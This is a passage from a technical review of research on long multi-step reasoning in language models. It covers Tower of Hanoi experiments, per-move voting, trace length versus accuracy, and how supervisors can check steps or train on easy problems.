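Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models can evidently give a method that solves the puzzle. But the computer that runs the program does all the repetition, so the test doesn't show whether a model could apply the step 32,767 times itself. Programs for this puzzle are also common enough that the models could have reproduced a memorized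 one.

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as they did without it. If they can't follow a procedure they are given, then finding one is not their only difficulty.

However, the procedures in the prompt were awkward to follow. The one for the Tower of Hanoi was recursive. To move $n$ disks, the model had to move the top $n - 1$, then the largest, then the $n - 1$ back on top of it, and each move of $n - 1$ disks expanded in the same way. To do this, a model has to keep track of which of these nested tasks are unfinished and where the disks are, but the required answer was a list of moves, which records neither. The third premise may therefore have failed even if the model interpreted every instruction correctly.

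The procedure for Checker Jumping was a search that tried every possible move and backed out of dead ends. Shojaee and colleagues used this puzzle to answer the objection that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm didn't help because the models already knew it. The answer is weak because the search procedure still left most of the work to the model. Neither experiment gave the models a rule that determines the next move from the current position.

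### Slips that look like a collapse

A sudden drop in accuracy can come from a small, constant error rate. If a model gets one move in 200 wrong and never corrects it, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Accuracy falls steeply because each added disk doubles the number of moves, even though no move is harder than the last. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which implies about one error per 150 moves. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of puzzles with nine disks, and Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed at nine.

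They also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always write its most probable token, to test whether random choices between tokens cause the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 then collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before, so random choices are not the main cause. But a model can also give a wrong token the highest probability, so the test doesn't rule out a steady rate of mistakes.

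Other results don't fit a constant error rate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around move 100 on average, it should have solved only about 73% of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same move on average in both, so something about the larger puzzles made errors more likely.

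Part of the original finding still holds after the replies. Reasoning models from early 2025 made wrong moves in long puzzles while well within their output limits. But the evidence doesn't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning, since slips and a poorly recorded state could cause much of the collapse. Newer models also got much further on a similar task. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 kept a running sum over more than 2,000 steps.

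### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, and called it separately for each move. Each call contained the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and this strategy:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
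- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

With four disks, the first moves look like this, with the top disk of each peg on the right:

```
moved     peg 1      peg 2      peg 3
          4 3 2 1    -          -
disk 1    4 3 2      1          -
disk 2    4 3        1          2
disk 1    4 3        -          2 1
disk 3    4          3          2 1
disk 1    4 1        3          2
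```

Each line contains everything needed to find the next one. The model returned the move and the new positions, and a program put both into the next call. Each call left out the rest of the history, so the text was about as long at move 900,000 as at move 9. The Markovian Thinker also limits the text in a model's context, but the model has to learn what to carry forward.

In preliminary tests with single moves, each model's error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so a position with more disks is not much harder to handle. This suggests that the longer text or the more complicated bookkeeping caused the extra errors on larger puzzles in the earlier experiments. The comparison is indirect because the earlier experiments used different models and prompts. Small models without long reasoning had error rates comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models and cost less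 per call.

### Why voting changes the scaling

Even an error rate of one in 1,000 moves would leave practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was $k$ votes ahead of every other answer.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If we switch every vote, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

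$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of 1% per call, this gives:

| Lead required | Wrong moves accepted | 50% horizon | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 moves | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 moves | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 670,000 moves | 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million moves | 4 |

Raising the required lead by one adds about one call per move but makes the horizon 99 times longer. The lead therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves $s$, and the total number of calls grows as $s \log s$. For 20 disks and a 95% chance of success, a lead of three is enough if the error rate per call is below about 0.37%.

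Voting on long stretches of moves works much less well because two answers count as the same only if every move matches. With a 1% error rate per move, voting on 100 moves at a time takes about 2.7 times as much compute as voting on single moves. Voting on 1,000 moves at a time takes about 23,000 times as much, because almost every attempt contains an error.

The calculation assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and that errors in different samples are independent. If a model prefers a wrong answer at even one step, more votes make that error more certain. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes such voting as stochastic redundancy, not a deterministic check. The system accepts the most popular answer without verifying that the move is legal.

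One step came close to failing and needed 18 votes. The wrong answers came from reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so that the bottom disk seemed to be on top. Two groups of votes had the same illegal move but different new positions. Since an answer consisted of both the move and the positions, this split the wrong votes.

Before counting votes, Meyerson and colleagues also discarded as suspicious any answer that ran over 750 tokens or had the wrong format. In one long answer, the model tried to move a disk that lay under another, wrote that the strategy no longer made sense, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It mainly reduced the number of steps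 at which the first two votes were both wrong.

### What people supplied

With these measures, the system made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran the calls one after another. They report how many of the million steps were still undecided after each round of votes, which suggests that they may have sampled many steps at once from positions they already knew to be correct. In a run without errors, both methods give the same result, because each accepted answer leads to the correct position for the next call.

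The researchers chose the strategy, decided what counted as one step, and wrote down which information each call needed. Their program fixed the number of moves in advance and rejected any answer that didn't list all 20 disks exactly once. The model therefore didn't have to find the step, keep track of the state or decide when to stop. The experiment is strong evidence that error correction can satisfy the fifth premise when people and software handle the others. It doesn't test whether training on short puzzles carries over to long ones, because nobody trained the model on short puzzles for this experiment.

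Chen and colleagues call the software around a model its harness, and consider it an open question how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from each. Here the harness contributed a lot by splitting a very long task into a million short ones, each of which fits easily in the model's context window.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model find the steps itself. It split multiplications into simpler parts, solved the parts and combined the results, with votes at each stage. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, though these numbers are still short.

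### Longer traces and wrong answers

Outside puzzles, nobody sets the number of steps, so researchers can only compare the traces that models happen to write. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 450 traces from each of four reasoning models on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and sorted each model's traces by length into ten equal groups.

| Model | Best group | Second-longest traces | Longest traces |
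|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was right less than half the time in its longest traces. Qwen3's accuracy was 15.6 points lower in its longest group of traces than in its best group, and lower still in the second-longest, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as essentially flat and put the longest group only a few points below the best. With 45 traces in each group, differences of a few points mean little, but the difference between Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 is large.

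Trace length could have no effect on accuracy and DeepSeek-R1 could still be less accurate on its longest traces, while Qwen3 is not. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy problems and 45% of hard ones, regardless of trace length, and writes more on hard problems. Its longest traces will then mostly be about hard problems, so their accuracy will be close to 45%. Zhai and colleagues also split the results into five levels of difficulty, but problems within a level still differ in difficulty. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1 writes unusually long traces when it has trouble with a problem, whereas Qwen3 writes at length on almost everything.

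Some long traces may also be wrong because they were cut off. Zhai and colleagues give a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. Qwen3's longest traces averaged 8,898 words, too many to fit, so the limit apparently didn't apply to all the models in the same way. If it applied to DeepSeek-R1, whose longest traces averaged about 4,500 words plus formulas, some of those traces may have ended before the answer.

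The length of a reasoning trace is also a poor measure of how many steps a problem needs. Zhai and colleagues cut correct traces short and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the set of problems. In one algebra problem, DeepSeek-R1's first step was enough, and the other 85 mostly rederived the same result. A problem about converting a number to another base needed all 45 steps, because each one used the result of the one before.

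Zhai and colleagues prove that a reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to stop, because another attempt can only raise its chance of success. Their proof assumes that further reasoning never undoes earlier progress and that length is unlimited. Neither assumption holds for real models, which may be why the theorem doesn't predict the shrinking reasoning traces that Shojaee and colleagues observed on the hardest puzzles.

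Researchers could test whether length itself causes errors by comparing long and short traces on the same problem. They could also give a model a correct partial solution and vary only the amount of text before it, as Sinha and colleagues did for running sums.

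## What the reduction offers a supervisor who can label only easy problems

A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, but in mathematics or programming a supervisor may have only their own judgement, which may be reliable only on easy problems. Such a supervisor could supply final answers or correct traces for easy problems, or judge single steps taken from hard ones.

| Label | What it supports | What it leaves unchecked |
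|---|---|---|
| Final answers to easy problems | Training finds the step (premise 2), but only weakly, because a shortcut can give the same answers | The steps, and everything that changes with length |
| Correct traces for easy problems | Training finds the step (premise 2), and the text holds the whole state (part of premise 3) | Whether the model finds the state in a longer text, copes with new states, recovers from errors and stops in the right place |
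| Judgements of single steps in hard problems | Steps from hard problems become familiar (premise 4), and someone catches errors (premise 5) | Whether the steps lead anywhere, and whether one is missing |

None of these labels affects whether one forward pass can compute a step, though whoever writes the traces can keep the steps small.

Judging a sample of steps gives much weaker assurance than judging all of them. In the theory of Liang and colleagues, the labelled steps can come from unrelated solutions, so a supervisor could pick steps from many hard problems and count the errors. But the chances of error add up along a solution. For a 1,000-step solution to fail less than 10% of the time, the model can make at most about one error in 10,000 steps. To be 95% sure of that, the supervisor would have to judge about 30,000 steps and find no errors, whereas checking one particular solution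 takes only 1,000 judgements.

### Training on easy problems

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, from January 2024, asks how much is lost when people label only easy questions. It compares accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, on hard ones and on none:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

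If a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training has recovered 80% of the gain from hard training. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the training consisted of ten examples in the prompt. On one set of science questions, easy labels led to higher accuracy on hard questions than hard labels did when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

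The test closest to the reduction used GSM8K word problems, with 2 or 3 steps in the easy examples and 6 to 11 in the hard ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the model, transfer looked weaker there than on the other tasks. A larger difference in school level also reduced transfer. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

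The paper suggests that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, and doesn't claim they teach new ones. It also can't rule out that the model saw the test questions in its earlier training. The results are encouraging for a supervisor who wants to direct a capable model, but they are weak evidence that a model can learn a step from short problems and repeat it on long ones.

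Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, and trained models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and it sometimes made the model perform worse on groups that were much easier or harder.

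People's ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to which problems were hard for the models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. This mismatch may explain part of the disagreement, because questions that are hard for people may not be much harder for a model than the ones it trained on. It can't explain all of it, since the 2024 paper also found good transfer with a model-based measure of difficulty.

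Reinforcement learning has given mixed results as well. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on easy mathematics problems brought large early gains on harder ones, but these gains levelled off as the problems became more complex. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method improved results on harder versions of the same planning tasks. There was almost no such benefit when the same procedure appeared in a different form, so a supervisor's easy examples may have to take the same form as the hard problems.

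### Checkers trained on easy problems

Supervision looks promising if checking a step is easier than finding it. If every step of a hard solution is as easy as the steps people have already labelled, a person, or a model trained on people's labels, can verify the solution one step at a time.

Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong steps and accepts all the right ones. Without the checker, only 37% of 100-step solutions contain no error. If the model redoes each rejected step until one passes, that share rises to about 90%, as if the model's error rate had fallen to 0.1%. This requires the checker to be as accurate on hard problems as it was on easy ones.

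*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, from March 2024, tested this on MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained checkers on levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a checker scored every step. The solutions then voted on the answer, with each vote weighted by the product of that solution's step scores.

Weighted voting beat plain majority voting, and by more on harder problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% across all difficulty levels. Similar models reached at most 46% with plain majority voting over 256 solutions.

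The researchers also used the checker's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, with much smaller gains on the hard levels:

| Training data | Easy levels, before and after | Hard levels, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (step labels from people) | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath (automatic step labels) | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

Judging by the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the models solved seven more of them in the first case and three more in the second. Rewarding only the final answers to easy problems had already produced gains of five and one. The checker therefore accounted for two more solved problems each time, which could be chance. The paper stresses that its best model beat an earlier one trained on all five levels, but the scores were 34.0% and 33.0%, and most of the improvement came from easy problems. The evidence is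 better for using checkers to pick among finished solutions than for using them to train a model.

Later tests showed that checkers get worse as problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. A checker's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists these scores, with the problem sets running from school level to olympiad level:

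| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on more, automatic labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to check | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The better-trained checker scored higher on every set, but it too scored 16 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest.

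There is mixed evidence on whether a supervisor can train a checker from final answers alone. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a checker trained only to predict whether the answer was right agreed more often with the checker trained on steps than with the actual results. However, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that checkers were much worse at locating errors when their step labels came from estimates of how likely each step was to lead to the right answer than when they came from a smaller number of human labels. These estimates don't measure whether a step is correct, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

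### Right answers from wrong steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested whether a right final answer is a sign that the steps were right too, as a supervisor who can check only the answer might assume. They used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and the solver must find one of them. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every line of a trace.

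The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on problems of up to 23 operations. They counted a trace as valid if it defined every name before using it, used the right inputs at each step, got the arithmetic right, and ended with the requested quantity.

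| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Within the trained range, correct answers almost always came with valid traces, but at 23 operations nearly a third came with invalid ones. Training for twice as long hardly changed this.

About half of these invalid traces had obvious faults, and most of those were too garbled for the program to parse. The other half looked fine until the program compared them with the problem. Nearly all of these used a wrong quantity in some step. For example, suppose a marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 of another organ. A trace that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the 18 other organs still gets the right total because both numbers are 21. In other traces, a later multiplication by zero removed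 the error. The model could still do the arithmetic but no longer reliably chose the right quantities, much like the fine-tuned models of Anil and colleagues that read the wrong bit in longer rows.

The figure of 31.6% probably doesn't apply to other tasks. iGSM replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23, so different quantities often have the same value and zeros are common. With larger numbers, a wrong input would rarely leave the answer unchanged. But Zheng and colleagues found a similar trend in ordinary mathematics with larger models. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The problems in these benchmarks differ in more than length, so the two studies support each other only in part.

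Other models in the iGSM experiments show how little a supervisor can infer from answers alone. One model, trained on traces that belonged to different problems, never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82% of problems within the trained range correctly. A model with no trace at all got 88%, so a single pass was enough for most of the short problems. On longer problems, both did about as well as always answering zero. Another model, trained on traces with the words in the first tenth in random order, also never wrote a valid trace, yet it matched the properly trained model at every length. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

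Their counts also support checking steps. At 23 operations, 1,735 of the 4,096 traces were valid, and 94% of those had the right answer, compared with 58% of all traces. A supervisor who accepted only valid traces would reject many correct answers, but few of the answers they accepted would be wrong. However, the program had a complete record of which quantities each step needed, which a person checking a new problem would have to work out.

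### When single steps can't be judged alone

Even in mathematics, people have trouble agreeing on which step is wrong. Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level training to find the first error in each solution. The solutions were split into steps so unevenly that the researchers first had a language model redraw the boundaries. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed among as many as five. A supervisor of an unsolved problem has no reference solution. In a legal argument or a policy recommendation, competent people may not even agree on what would make a step correct, which would leave no settled step function to learn or check.

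A solution can also be wrong because it leaves something out. One problem in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. A model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that the volume is $s^3$, that $s^3 = 1$, that $s = 1$ and that the area is $6 \cdot 1^2 = 6$. Each line is true in feet, but the model never converted the area to square inches, which would have given 864. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification as an error, but a checker has to notice that it is missing.

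In other problems, the hard part is choosing the steps. A chess player can lose while making only legal moves, and a proof can include correct lines that don't help to reach the conclusion. Puduppully and colleagues tested for this weakness by changing only the question at the end of a problem. The training questions had always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the question asked for an earlier quantity in problems with more irrelevant information, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of those steps led towards the last quantity, so the model had partly learned to work towards the end of the chain instead of towards what the question asked for.

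### Checking the plan as well

One reply is that planning can also be broken into checkable steps. The model first divides the problem into a few parts, and the supervisor checks whether solving those parts would solve the whole. They then do the same for each large part. If a solution has 1,000 steps and each plan has ten parts, this adds only 111 checks (100 + 10 + 1).

Such a check could have caught the mistake with the cube, because a plan to find the side and then the area has no step involving inches. In iGSM, a model can plan by repeating an easy step. It starts from the quantity in the question, lists the quantities that one depends on, and does the same for each item on the list. A supervisor can compare every list with the problem.

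The reply works well for finished solutions in fields with clear standards. Someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to confirm that two lemmas together imply the theorem. But the check at the top of the plan covers the whole problem and may be much harder than the checks at the bottom. To approve a plan for finding every security flaw in a program, for instance, the supervisor has to know whether the plan overlooks any kind of flaw. If the supervisor divides that question into parts, they still have to know whether the parts together cover every kind of flaw.

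Plans are harder to judge while the work is in progress. A plan can be logically sound but depend on a lemma that is false or nobody can prove, and the supervisor may not find out until someone tries. Estimating how often a step leads to a correct answer is a reasonable way to judge how promising the step is, though such estimates are poor at locating errors. They also require a way to recognise a correct answer, which a supervisor may not have for a hard problem.
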